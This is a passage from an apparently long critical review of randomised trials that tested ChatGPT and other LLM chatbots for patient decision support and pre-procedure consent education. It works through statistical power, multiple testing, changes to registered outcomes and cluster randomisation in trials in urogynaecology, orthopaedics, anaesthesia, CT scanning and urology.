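With only a pre-visit group and a usual-care group, a favourable result would have been hard to explain. The women who used ChatGPT after the visit had the same introduction, few minutes of use and novelty, but used it too late to change what they said to the doctor. Including them could have helped show whether any benefit came from a change in the consultation or from the features both ChatGPT groups shared.

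| Decisional conflict lower in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pre-visit group only | Patients asked better questions or followed the doctor more easily |
| The after-visit group only | ChatGPT helped patients make sense of what the doctor had said |
| Both chatbot groups equally | The information helped whenever it came, or patients liked the extra attention |

None of these patterns appeared. The after-visit group still makes bad timing a less plausible explanation for the null result. If the pre-visit session had failed only because the women did not yet know their diagnosis, and so did not know what to ask, the after-visit session should have done better.

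The first questionnaire included questions about the chatbot, so women in the after-visit group presumably filled it in after using ChatGPT. If so, all three groups had already seen the doctor when they first rated their decisional conflict.

### How large an effect could 42 patients per group reveal?

Randomising 125 people to three groups leaves about 42 in each. The formula that gave the number of patients needed in the cataract example can be turned round to give the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting:

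standard deviation × √(15.7 ÷ patients per group)

With 42 patients per group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of 0.61 standard deviations or more. The Hartford abstract does not give the standard deviation needed to convert this into points, but the one from a Dutch trial of a web-based decision aid for prolapse is a reasonable substitute.

Drost, Stegeman and colleagues (2022), in *A web-based decision aid for shared decision making in pelvic organ prolapse*, reported DCS scores as a sum from 16 to 80. The standard deviations were 8.66 in the decision-aid group and 10.87 in the usual-care group. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by 25 converts these to 13.5 and 17.0 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. Combined, they come to about 15.6, so the smallest difference the Hartford trial could reliably detect is:

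15.6 × 0.61 ≈ 9.5 points

The chance of detecting an effect falls quickly as the effect gets smaller. The table assumes the same standard deviation and two groups of 42, with chances rounded to the nearest 5%.

| True reduction in DCS score | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 15% |
| 5 points | 30% |
| 7.2 points (average for older decision aids) | 55% |
| 9.5 points | 80% |
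| 12 points | 95% |

If ChatGPT worked as well as the average decision aid, a trial of this size would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the effect. Combining the two chatbot groups, to compare about 83 women with 42, lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference only a little, to about 8 points.

If the researchers used analysis of variance, the standard test for comparing three averages, the P values imply that no two groups differed by more than about 3 points straight after the visit (P = 0.691) or about 2 points at three months. The 95% confidence interval around a difference between two groups would extend roughly 7 points either way, so pre-visit ChatGPT could plausibly have lowered the score by at most about 10 points. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit, but it can't distinguish the modest benefit that older decision aids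 usually deliver from no benefit.

### Little conflict left to remove

Wood and colleagues describe decisional conflict as low, so there may have been a floor effect. Conflict may have been about as low as in the Dutch trial, where both groups averaged about 21, below the 25 that a patient scores by answering "agree" to every statement. To improve by 9.5 points from 21, a typical woman would have to change about six of her 16 answers from "agree" to "strongly agree".

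Drost and colleagues also found no benefit on this scale. The women in their trial could choose between pelvic floor exercises, a pessary (a removable device that supports the womb) and surgery. All received leaflets, and the intervention group also got an online decision aid with the same facts plus exercises to clarify what they valued. Average scores were 20.8 with the aid and 21.3 without it. This trial also fell short of its planned size, with 96 women instead of at least 332, but a half-point difference does not suggest an effect that a larger trial would have confirmed.

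Other urogynaecology studies are consistent with these findings. *Decision Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder* followed 25 patients who received a decision aid, all of whom scored below 25 afterwards. The study had no control group, so something other than the aid may explain the scores. Mou and Bulczy (2026), in *Patient Decision Aids for Women With Urinary Incontinence*, reviewed nine studies with 956 women and found lower conflict among those who used decision aids. But most of the evidence was not randomised, and they concluded that it did not show that the aids had caused the reduction.

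The consultation may have resolved most of the Hartford women's decisional conflict before they filled in the scale. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients completed the DCS before and after counselling about treatment for kidney disease. The average score fell from 56.6 to 9.9 with usual care and from 43.5 to 9.4 in the group that also had a decision aid. After adjustment, the aid made no difference (−0.05 points, confidence interval −2.57 to 2.47).

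A good consultation in Hartford could have erased a difference between the groups in the same way. To detect such a difference, the researchers would have needed to give patients the scale after they used the chatbot and before they saw the doctor. Even a clear benefit at that point might be worth little to a clinic if it disappeared half an hour later, unless patients also made better use of the consultation.

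Usual care in Hartford may also have included written information. An earlier trial at the same hospital planned to post a prolapse decision aid to half of 126 women before their first visit. According to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of a Decision Aid on Decision Making*, the clinic routinely posted an information packet to all new patients. If the clinic still did so in 2024, any benefit from ChatGPT had to go beyond what the packet and the doctor already provided.

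### CHAT-OA: filling in the blanks before seeing an orthopaedic surgeon

The arthritis trial used a chatbot in a more structured way. *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, by Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues, enrolled people with hip or knee osteoarthritis before they saw an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of California, Davis. Control patients received usual care.

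Patients in the chatbot group started by filling in the blanks in a prompt with details about themselves, so unlike the Hartford patients, they did not have to think of an opening question. The chatbot replied with information about their diagnosis, tailored to their treatment goals.

The interim analysis covers 51 patients, 81% of whom had a joint replaced. (No whole number out of 51 rounds to 81%, so data on the operation were probably missing for a few patients.) Patients who used the chatbot scored significantly lower, meaning better, on four parts of the DCS.

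| Part of the DCS | Result |
|---|---|
| Values clarity subscale | 8.3 with the chatbot, 22.6 with usual care (P = 0.041) |
| Benefits | Lower with the chatbot (P = 0.029) |
| Choice | Lower with the chatbot (P = 0.042) |
| Decision making | Lower with the chatbot (P = 0.044) |

A patient who answers "agree" to all three values clarity statements scores 25, and one who answers "strongly agree" to two and "agree" to the third scores 8.3. So the average control patient already agreed that they were clear about what mattered to them, and the average chatbot patient agreed more strongly.

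The difference of 14.3 points is nearly twice the 7.9 points by which older decision aids improved this subscale in the Cochrane review, but the estimate is very imprecise. If the researchers used an ordinary t-test, the P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about half a point to 28 points, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

Significant results from small trials also tend to exaggerate the true effect. Given the number of patients in this trial and the variation in their scores, a difference had to reach nearly 14 points to be significant. If the chatbot's true effect on values clarity was 7.9 points, the same as for older decision aids, the trial had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference, and any such difference would have been at least 1.7 times the true effect.

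Reviewers rated every chatbot output 0 out of 5 for harm, but this result also needs cautious interpretation. If about 25 patients used the chatbot, 25 harmless outputs are still consistent with a true rate of harmful outputs of up to about one in nine. Harm ratings also do not measure accuracy or completeness, so an answer rated harmless could still omit the option that would have suited the patient best.

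### Four significant results, but out of how many?

As in the tonsillitis pilot, testing the parts of a questionnaire one by one raises the risk of false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, if the chatbot has no effect and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95^(number of tests)

The DCS offers many opportunities, because researchers can test each of its 16 statements, each of its five subscales and the total.

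| What researchers test | Tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Total score only | 1 | 5% |
| Five subscales | 5 | 23% |
| Sixteen statements | 16 | 56% |
| Statements, subscales and total | 22 | 68% |

Lum and colleagues probably tested individual statements as well as subscales, because "benefits", "choice" and "decision making" are not the names of subscales. The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard against false positives, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 22 tests, each P value would have to be below 0.0023 to be significant. The smallest one here is 0.029, which is above even the 0.01 threshold that would apply if they had tested only the five subscales.

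Lum and colleagues found four significant results, all in the chatbot's favour. If their 16 tests were independent, chance would produce four less than 1% of the time. The probability is higher here because answers to the DCS are not independent. A patient who feels sure of the best choice usually also feels well informed and satisfied, so if a few confident patients happen to land in one group, many of that group's scores improve together.

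Suppose this overlap gives the answers to any two statements a correlation of 0.5, and the chatbot does nothing. The chance of at least one significant result among the 16 statements falls from 56% to about 37%, because there are fewer separate chances of an error. But the chance of four or more rises from under 1% to about 6%, and in half of those cases the results would favour the control group. Four results favouring the chatbot are therefore somewhat unusual under pure chance, but they are much weaker evidence than four separate findings would be. The four P values, which all lie between 0.029 and 0.044, also weaken the evidence slightly, since a strong real effect usually produces some much smaller ones.

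Lum and colleagues write that other parts of the scale moved in the same direction and were probably not statistically significant because the sample was small. That may be true, but a small sample also makes the significant results less trustworthy, for the reasons above.

### What the registry promised

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming a main outcome in advance. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, CHAT-OA had a recruitment target of 100 patients and two primary outcomes: the total DCS score and the Beck Anxiety Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire. Patients were to complete both within a week of the clinic visit, after one month and after six months.

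The interim abstract gives neither the total DCS score nor any result for anxiety, so it doesn't answer the question the trial was set up to answer. The total may have improved too, but when a report gives significant results for parts of a scale and omits the total, readers should assume the total was unimpressive until they see it.

Testing interim results also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test one outcome halfway through a trial and again at the end, both times at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8%. Researchers who plan to claim success early therefore use stricter thresholds.

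By April 2026 the trial had stopped recruiting, and the researchers expected to finish in August. Final results had not appeared by early December 2026. With 50 patients in each group, the complete trial will have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. That is only slightly smaller than the difference the Hartford trial could detect, and larger than the 0.3 to 0.4 that O'Connor's group usually plans to detect.

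### Why the results might differ

Both trials used usual care as the control, so the control arm does not explain the contrast, but the patients' decisions might. Most CHAT-OA patients went on to have a major operation, while many of the Hartford women may have faced a less serious decision. In the Dutch prolapse trial, 36 of 96 women chose surgery, and most of the others chose a pessary, which a patient can stop using. A serious, irreversible choice could cause more conflict and leave more for a chatbot to relieve.

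The scores give little support to this idea. The CHAT-OA control group averaged 22.6 on values clarity, which does not suggest that people were struggling badly with the decision. Many people referred to a joint surgeon have had years of pain in which to work out what they want. Participants also filled in the scale a month after the consultation. By then some may have made their choice, or even had the operation, and people often feel clearer once they have committed themselves.

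Tailoring is a more promising explanation. Patients who fill in a form about their goals have to think about what they value, even before the chatbot replies. Such a form should improve values clarity in particular, which is the only DCS subscale for which Lum and colleagues report a significant difference. The Hartford women asked about their symptoms, and nothing in the procedure prompted them to say what they hoped to get from treatment.

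Another trial in knee osteoarthritis provides some support for tailoring. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* found that a personalised decision aid, which was not a chatbot, improved the quality of patients' decisions, shared decision-making and satisfaction without significantly changing consultation length. However, the Dutch prolapse aid was built around exercises to clarify values, and decisional conflict was the same with and without it. If tailoring is what helped in CHAT-OA, a paper form with the same blanks might have worked about as well as the chatbot. A trial could test this by giving the form to both groups and the chatbot to only one.

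Starting scores could also matter a lot. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* describes a trial in which the average DCS score fell from 53 to 31 among men who used a decision aid and stayed close to 50 in the control group. Patients who start at 21 cannot drop by 22 points. In the hereditary-cancer pilot by Tundealao and colleagues, the control group averaged 53 and the gap between the groups was nearly 20 points.

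Lum and colleagues collected baseline measures and report that the two groups had similar demographics, but they do not report whether the groups began with similar decisional conflict. With about 25 patients in each group, chance alone would create a baseline gap of 7 points or more on values clarity in nearly a third of trials. A 7-point gap in the chatbot group's favour could account for half of the reported difference. An analysis that adjusts for each patient's starting score would show whether a baseline gap explains the result.

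It is also possible that there is no contrast to explain. Values clarity makes up three of the 16 statements on the DCS, so an improvement of 14.3 points on that subscale alone lowers the total score by only:

14.3 × 3 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.7 points

If ChatGPT had produced exactly that improvement in Hartford and changed nothing else, the trial would have had about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant difference in the total score. But it would almost certainly have detected an improvement of 14 points across the whole scale. How far the two trials disagree therefore depends on CHAT-OA's primary outcome, the total DCS score, which Lum and colleagues have not yet reported.

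## Understanding risks before a consent conversation: PEAR in anaesthesia and PIA in CT scanning

The patients in the Hartford and California trials were comparing treatments. Someone about to have an anaesthetic or a CT scan usually has less to choose between, but a doctor still has to explain the risks and obtain consent. Two trials, one in Singapore and one in Germany, tested whether a chatbot using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) could do some of the explaining first. In both, patients felt about as well informed with the chatbot as without it, and doctors spent less time on each patient who used it. Neither trial reported testing patients' knowledge.

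### PEAR's equivalence trial

PEAR (Preoperative Education of Anaesthesia Risks) is a chatbot from Singapore General Hospital that bases its answers on the hospital's consent materials. Patients can ask it questions in English, Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) reports a trial with 130 adults awaiting planned surgery. Half used PEAR before the standard consultation with an anaesthetist, and the other half had only the consultation.

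After the consultation, both groups rated three things from 1 to 5. The equivalence margin was 0.5 points, so the groups would count as equivalent if the data ruled out a difference that large or larger in either direction.

| Patient's own rating | PEAR group minus control group | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the risks | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.13 |
| Confidence in the anaesthetic plan | −0.05 | −0.22 to 0.13 |
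| Ability to recall and explain the key risks | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 |

On the first rating, the PEAR group scored 0.03 points lower, with an interval from 0.19 points worse to 0.13 points better. The whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so this rating meets the criterion, as do the other two.

Equivalence trials usually use a 90% interval because they check each end separately, with a 5% risk of error each time. The more familiar 95% interval would be slightly wider here, about −0.22 to 0.16, and would also fall within the equivalence margins.

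Whether a difference is statistically significant is a separate question, as two invented intervals show.

| 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.19 to 0.13 (PEAR, understanding) | No | Yes |
| −0.30 to −0.10 (invented) | Yes, PEAR is worse | Yes |
| −0.60 to 0.10 (invented) | No | No |

In the second row, PEAR is almost certainly slightly worse, but the difference is too small to matter under the trial's rule. In the third row, the trial's result is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

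### How much is half a point?

An average loss of half a point could mean that half the patients moved down one step, for example from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree". Many anaesthetists would probably not call that equivalent.

The margin also looks wide beside the spread of patients' scores, which the intervals imply. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the first rating that distance is 0.16 points, so with 65 patients in each group the standard deviation is about:

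(0.16 ÷ 1.645) × √(65 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.55

Half a point is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations for understanding and 0.7 to 0.8 for the other two ratings. For comparison, decision aids raised cancer patients' knowledge by 0.91 standard deviations in the review by Chen and colleagues. Knowledge tests and self-ratings measure different things, but a margin that allows a difference of that size is generous.

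The least favourable end of any interval is −0.22, so PEAR would have passed on all three ratings even with a stricter margin of 0.35.

A standard deviation of 0.55 on a five-point scale also means most patients gave the same answer or neighbouring ones. If nearly everyone agrees with the statements, two groups will look alike even when one has learned less.

### Both groups saw the anaesthetist

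The trial compared PEAR plus a consultation with a consultation alone. Even if PEAR had taught patients nothing, the consultation could have brought both groups to the same level of knowledge, as counselling did in the kidney-care study. Equivalent scores after the consultation therefore cannot show that PEAR could replace the anaesthetist.

The final scores would be more informative if the PEAR group had shorter consultations. Equal ratings after less time with the anaesthetist would suggest that PEAR had done some of the anaesthetist's work, at least as far as patients could judge. Checking this requires the length of the conversation alone, but Ke's abstract gives only the combined time for consultation and documentation.

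### Did patients understand before they met the anaesthetist?

The title of Ke's paper makes a stronger claim, that PEAR "establishes" understanding before patients meet a clinician. The evidence is that the PEAR group's ratings straight after the chat did not differ significantly from the control group's ratings after the consultation. This is the right comparison for testing whether PEAR can do the anaesthetist's explaining, because only the control group had seen the anaesthetist when they gave these ratings.

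PEAR alone was probably equivalent to the consultation by the trial's own standard, although a non-significant difference does not normally establish equivalence. If the ratings varied as little before the consultation as after it (a standard deviation of about 0.6), any difference larger than about 0.21 points would have been significant. Even if PEAR had been worse by that much, the 90% confidence interval would have reached only to about −0.38, which is inside the margin.

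The more serious problem is that patients in the chatbot group gave their ratings before speaking to the anaesthetist, so they could not know what the chatbot had left out. Control patients had already heard a doctor discuss their own operation and health, so "agree" could refer to quite different amounts of information in the two groups.

It is also unclear how much of the PEAR group's understanding came from PEAR. People who have had an anaesthetic before may already feel that they know the risks. If the group's average rating was 3.9 before the chat and 4.1 after it, PEAR would have added very little. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, these patients did rate themselves before using the chatbot, but Ke's abstract does not report those scores. It also does not report whether the group's ratings rose again after the consultation, which would show whether the anaesthetist still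 had something to add.

The researchers planned to blind the outcome assessor, but this offers little protection when patients assess themselves and know whether they used the chatbot.

### A quiz and an anxiety scale that the trial did not report

The researchers originally planned to test patients' knowledge. An early copy of the registry entry, MedPath's *Effectiveness of Large Language Model for Anaesthesia and Procedural Consent*, lists the main outcome as the Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test, a multiple-choice test scored from 0 to 20. Patients were to take it within 30 minutes of the counselling session. The registered outcomes had changed considerably by the end of April 2026.

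| | Registered in 2025 | Registered by 30 April 2026 | Reported by Ke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowledge test (main outcome) | Three self-ratings (main outcome) | Three self-ratings |
| Anxiety | 20-item questionnaire, before and after | None | None |
| Opinion of the chatbot | System Usability Scale | Usefulness, ease of use, attitude and intention to use | High acceptance on all measures |
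| Satisfaction | Survey mentioned in the description | None | Preference for AI-assisted education or the usual consultation |

The copies of the registry entry do not show exactly when the outcomes changed. According to Syfrah, the first patient enrolled in January 2026, the last patient's final visit was on 27 April, and the researchers submitted their latest update three days later. If that update introduced the new outcomes, the researchers registered them after the last visit.

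There may be an innocent explanation. The researchers have ratings from patients who enrolled in January, so they must already have been collecting them then. They may have chosen the new outcomes beforehand and been slow to update the registry. Ke also says the margin was fixed in advance, but neither MedPath's copy nor Syfrah's mentions equivalence or a margin.

Even so, the trial lost its most useful measurement, a quiz given after the chat and again after the consultation, which would have directly tested the claim in the paper's title. The anxiety questionnaire also mattered, because a chatbot that explains rare but frightening complications could leave patients better informed but more afraid.

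Another trial of anaesthesia education measured these things in more detail. In *Improved Perioperative Risk Education*, researchers in Bonn randomly assigned patients to use an online tool about anaesthetic risks or watch a video with general safety information about the hospital before the consultation. Giving the control group a video helps to separate the effect of the risk information from that of extra attention. *The Influence of Anesthesiologist Gender and Experience on Risk Understanding*, a further analysis of the trial, distinguishes patients' overall understanding from the number of risks they could recall and the number the anaesthetist mentioned. The researchers measured anxiety at the start, after the online education and after the consultation. Similar measurements in Singapore could have shown which part of a patient's understanding came from PEAR and which from the anaesthetist.

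### Nineteen minutes, and errors in the notes

PEAR cut the combined time for consultation and documentation by 19.3 minutes per patient. The two need separating because only a shorter consultation reduces patients' time with the anaesthetist. Patients lost only about four minutes of conversation if 15 of the minutes saved came from writing notes, but a great deal more if 15 came from the conversation itself.

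PEACH, an earlier chatbot at the same hospital, gives some reason for caution about time savings. It helps doctors with preoperative assessments and notes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports that PEACH's randomised trial found no significant overall reduction in documentation time. A news item from Singapore General Hospital (SGH) said that PEACH saved nearly six minutes per patient, but that figure matches the saving for moderately complex patients only. The review also criticises the trial for counting in the comparison group 26 cases in which doctors had access to PEACH but did not use it, which weakens randomisation's protection against bias.

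SGH says its preoperative clinic sees about 120 patients a day. If all of them used PEAR and the saving held, the clinic would save nearly 39 hours of work a day. Ke projects a net benefit of 0.99 million Singapore dollars a year (about 780,000 US dollars). The hospital would gain that money only if it used the freed hours, for instance to see more patients.

Clinicians found inaccuracies in the documentation of 16.9% of encounters, or 11 of 65 if the figure refers to the PEAR group. At 120 patients a day, that rate would produce about 20 inaccurate records daily. All the errors were minor or moderate, but with only 65 encounters, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 5%. Clinicians therefore have to check every record, and the 19.3 minutes are a real saving only if they account for that checking.

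These errors are in the notes, so they do not show how often PEAR told patients something wrong. A mistake in the notes can still affect care if an anaesthetist later relies on them for a patient's allergies or previous reactions.

Sixty-three per cent of participants preferred AI-assisted education to the traditional consultation. In this trial, "AI-assisted" meant using the chatbot as well as seeing the anaesthetist, so a patient could prefer it and still want to see the doctor.

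### PIA: chatbot first, then the radiologist

The German trial came closer to comparing a chatbot with a doctor. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, Busch, Kaibel and colleagues (2025) tested PIA (Patient Information Assistant), which they built with GPT-4o and paragraphs taken mainly from CT information sheets. PIA covers the scan's purpose, procedure, alternatives, precautions and possible harms. Patients used it on an iPad and could have the answers read aloud.

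Over four days in late 2024, the researchers invited 134 patients and enrolled 86, with 43 in each group. Patients in the PIA group used the chatbot, answered six questions and then had the usual, legally required conversation with a doctor. Control patients had the conversation first and then answered the same questions. The ratings therefore compare PIA alone with the doctor alone, unlike PEAR's main outcome.

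| Rating (out of 10, higher is better) | After PIA alone | After the doctor alone | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the information | 8.64 | 8.86 | 0.82 |
| Coverage of everything necessary | 8.67 | 8.81 | 0.58 |
| Feeling well informed | 8.81 | 8.93 | 0.35 |
| Satisfaction with how they got the information | 8.88 | 9.16 | 0.14 |
| Help in reducing worries | 8.14 | 8.77 | 0.13 |
| Freedom from remaining worries | 6.46 | 8.30 | 0.003 |

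Busch and colleagues planned the study to detect a one-point difference and set no equivalence margin. Their figures give a 90% confidence interval for feeling well informed that runs from about 0.7 points worse with PIA to 0.4 points better. This would fit within a margin of one point, which on a ten-point scale is about as generous as half a point on a five-point scale. But this is a rough check made after the fact, and these ratings do not measure knowledge either.

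Two radiologists read every chat and rated each one "very good" or "excellent" overall. This is encouraging evidence of the answers' quality, but a CT scan is a fairly simple subject. Busch and colleagues expect the program to have more difficulty with complex procedures, because it is more likely to retrieve the wrong passage from a larger set of documents.

### Patients were more worried after PIA

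The only significant difference in the ratings favoured the doctor. After PIA, patients scored 1.84 points worse on remaining worries, or about 0.6 standard deviations. This difference (P = 0.003) would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six questions, which requires a P value below 0.0083.

Busch and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which LLMs wrote more empathetic replies than doctors. They suggest that a doctor in the room can make eye contact, notice a puzzled look and rephrase. They had also instructed PIA to keep its answers short, which may have made it less reassuring.

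Differences between the groups could also explain part of the gap. Nine of the 43 control patients described their health as very good, compared with one of 42 in the PIA group, and healthier people may have less to fear from what a scan will show. The researchers did not measure worries beforehand. The PIA patients had also not yet spoken with the doctor, and that conversation may have relieved their worries later.

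After that conversation, the PIA group said which method they preferred. Thirty of the 43 liked both equally, eight preferred the doctor and five preferred PIA. The contrast with PEAR's 63% may partly reflect the question, because PIA's patients could choose "both equally" and their alternative to the doctor was the chatbot by itself. Donner (2025) also found a strong preference for doctor-led consent in a study of an AI chatbot for hip replacement, so the trials do not suggest that most patients want to skip the conversation.

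### From 195 seconds to 120

The median conversation with the doctor lasted 120 seconds in the PIA group (interquartile range 100 to 140) and 195 seconds in the control group (170 to 220). For groups of this size, ranges that far apart would normally give a P value much smaller than the reported 0.04. Some conversations may have been unusually long or short, or the P value may be a misprint.

PIA shortened the consent conversation by 38%, but that is only 75 seconds. In their introduction, Busch and colleagues cite research from 1989 in which consent for contrast dye took 11.4 minutes per patient, or 5.7 hours for 30 patients a day. At their own hospital, 30 conversations of 195 seconds would take about an hour and 38 minutes, and PIA would save about 38 minutes. Staff would also have to hand out the iPads and help some patients use them.

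Similar time savings may be possible without a chatbot. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* cites earlier studies in which multimedia or electronic consent materials, given before the consultation, cut explanation time by about 30% to 60% without worsening patients' understanding, anxiety or satisfaction.

### Is a shorter consent conversation better?

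Saving time is a sensible aim when the doctor repeats the same facts to every patient. Patients can learn general information about a scan or an anaesthetic at home and review it, which is hard to do while a doctor is waiting for a signature. The doctor can then start with what the patient did not understand. Most patients in the hernia study wanted to sign before the day of surgery, so explaining earlier could be an improvement even if the total time stayed the same.

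But the consent conversation also lets the doctor check that the patient has understood, and lets the patient raise something that changes the plan. A professional singer may care far more than most people about hoarseness from a breathing tube. A chatbot can mention hoarseness to everyone, but the anaesthetist may be able to offer the singer a different technique. Doctors can check understanding with "teach-back", in which patients explain the risks in their own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. Doing this properly takes time, so it is easy to drop from a two-minute conversation.

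Ke argues that after using a chatbot, patients can spend the consultation checking their understanding, relating the risks to their own case and making decisions with the doctor. That would be a good use of the time, but the hoped-for improvement in consent then depends on clinicians spending with the patient at least some of the time that the economic estimate counts as saved.

A conversation can also become shorter for good or bad reasons. Patients may have fewer questions because the chatbot has answered them, or the doctor may assume that the chatbot covered everything and move straight to the form. Consultation time alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, yet it is the main outcome of one surgical consent trial on the ISRCTN register, with patients' understanding and anxiety among the secondary outcomes.

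Counting patients' questions and the risks the doctor explains, as the Bonn researchers did, would help to tell these cases apart. A knowledge test after the consultation would also help, with a margin for how much less patients may understand in exchange for the time saved. In the German trial, asking the PIA group about their worries again after the doctor's visit would have shown whether two minutes were enough to address them.

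## Chatbots compared with clinicians' own teaching before surgery or treatment

Most patients in the next six studies had already chosen their treatment and were waiting for an operation or about to start weekly injections. Decisional conflict matters less at that stage, so the researchers measured satisfaction, anxiety and, much less often, knowledge.

In all six studies, the comparison group had a doctor or nurse explain things in person. The chatbot replaced a clinician's teaching session in only two of them. In the other four, patients who got the chatbot's answers also had a doctor in the room or saw one afterwards, which may make these studies an easier test for the chatbot.

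### ChatGPT, Ernie Bot or a urologist

*Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 75 adults in Dongguan, China, who needed surgery for urinary stones and had never had an operation. Twelve hours before surgery, a urologist gave every patient the same standard consultation. One group of 25 then spent half an hour asking ChatGPT (GPT-4o) questions. A second group did the same with Ernie Bot 3.5, an LLM chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and a third had another half-hour with a urologist.

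| Median score | ChatGPT | Ernie Bot | Urologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the session | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Anxiety straight after it | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Anxiety three hours before surgery | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Anxiety three hours after surgery | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Satisfaction with the teaching (out of 10) | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Questions asked per patient | 23 | 10 | 11 |
| Errors found (total for the group) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

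The urologist lowered anxiety most, followed by ChatGPT. The trial measured anxiety with a short form of the State–Trait Anxiety Inventory, using a cut-off of 9.5 for high anxiety. Only the urologist's group had a median score below the cut-off straight after the session, and no group did three hours before surgery. No group had the standard consultation alone, so the trial can't show how much either chatbot added to it.

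Patients were most satisfied with ChatGPT, the only one of the three with any recorded errors, and least satisfied with Ernie Bot, which had none, so satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. The paper's text describes the difference in satisfaction between ChatGPT and the urologist as non-significant, but its table gives P = 0.03, which matches the test statistic printed beside it. Zhang and colleagues think stricter content rules made Ernie Bot's answers less detailed, but it was also the older model by more than a year.

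Some of the trial's results are implausibly consistent. The published statistics imply that all 25 Ernie Bot patients reported more pain three hours after surgery than any of the 25 patients taught by a urologist. Pain depends on the operation, the anaesthetic and the person, so it is hard to believe that half an hour of conversation outweighed all of these in every case. A data error or an unrecorded difference in care seems more likely, and either would make the trial's other large effects less trustworthy.

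The researchers also excluded people with a strong prejudice against AI, and everyone they enrolled was at low surgical risk. The ratings might have been lower among the patients a hospital normally teaches.

### Shorter talks before prostate surgery in Shanghai

The largest of the six studies took place at Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center, among men about to have their prostate removed for cancer. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports the results, which were presented at a conference in February 2026. In the trial, 138 men received personalised answers to their questions from an LLM, and 130 controls had standard communication. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, researchers checked every answer before a patient saw it, and both groups then had the usual talk with the surgical team.

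| Outcome | AI answers and surgeon | Surgeon only |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0–21, median) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Doctor's workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 37 | 54 |
| Average length of the talk | 10.8 minutes | 19.4 minutes |

All three differences had P values below 0.001. The ASCO Post mistakenly gives the last figure as 19.4 "months". In an exploratory analysis, the AI's answers appeared to reduce anxiety even without the surgeon's talk.

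The anxiety result is hard to interpret. The standard GAD-7 measures how often people have felt nervous or worried over the past two weeks. According to the registry entry, the men were due to complete it 24 hours after the talk, so unless the researchers reworded it, most of the period it covers came before the men had learned anything from either source. The conference report also gives only the final scores, so the AI group may already have been calmer at the start, which would account for some of the three-point gap.

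The workload and timing results are more credible because the doctors did not know which patients had used the AI, although some must have guessed when a patient arrived with few questions left. But the 8.6 minutes saved count only the surgeon's talk, not the time someone spent checking the AI's answers. The researchers collected 3,507 questions, about 13 per patient. If checking each answer took 39 seconds, that would cancel the saving. The researchers say they want to reduce the burden of manual review.

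The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists a planned enrolment of 160 men and four main outcomes, all about emotions or coping. The doctors' workload, which the conference report presents alongside anxiety, was not among them.

### Assigning rooms instead of patients

The Fudan researchers randomised rooms rather than individual men. Randomising whole groups is called cluster randomisation, and it is useful in a hospital because men in neighbouring beds will talk. If one has an AI's answers on his phone and the other is in the control group, the second man may well read them too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

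The cost is that people in the same room tend to resemble each other. They share nurses and noise, and one frightened patient can unsettle the rest. Each extra patient from a room therefore adds less new information than a patient from somewhere else. Statisticians divide the number of patients by a "design effect" to find how many independent patients the sample is worth:

1 + (patients per room − 1) × correlation within rooms

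If the correlation between patients in the same room is 0.05 and each room supplied four patients, the design effect is 1.15 and the effective sample size is about 233 rather than 268. But if the trial used the same ten rooms throughout, with about 27 men passing through each, the design effect is about 2.3 and the effective sample size is only about 117. An analysis that treats the men as 268 independent patients would then give P values that are too small.

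The precision lost by randomising rooms instead of patients probably doesn't matter much in this trial. Judging by the published spread of scores, a three-point gap in anxiety would be far too large to be due to chance, even with 117 patients. How patients were assigned to rooms is a bigger concern. If the person assigning them knows which rooms have the AI, they may steer nervous or keen patients there without meaning any harm. With few rooms, chance can also give one group the quieter rooms, and recruiting more patients won't fix that. The Dutch trial of fall-prevention software, which randomised only six general practices, had the same problem.

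The conference report leaves out three things a reader would need to know: how many rooms there were, whether staff filled them before or after the researchers assigned them, and whether the analysis accounted for them. The registry entry doesn't mention rooms.

### A "digital clinician" that taught more and pleased less

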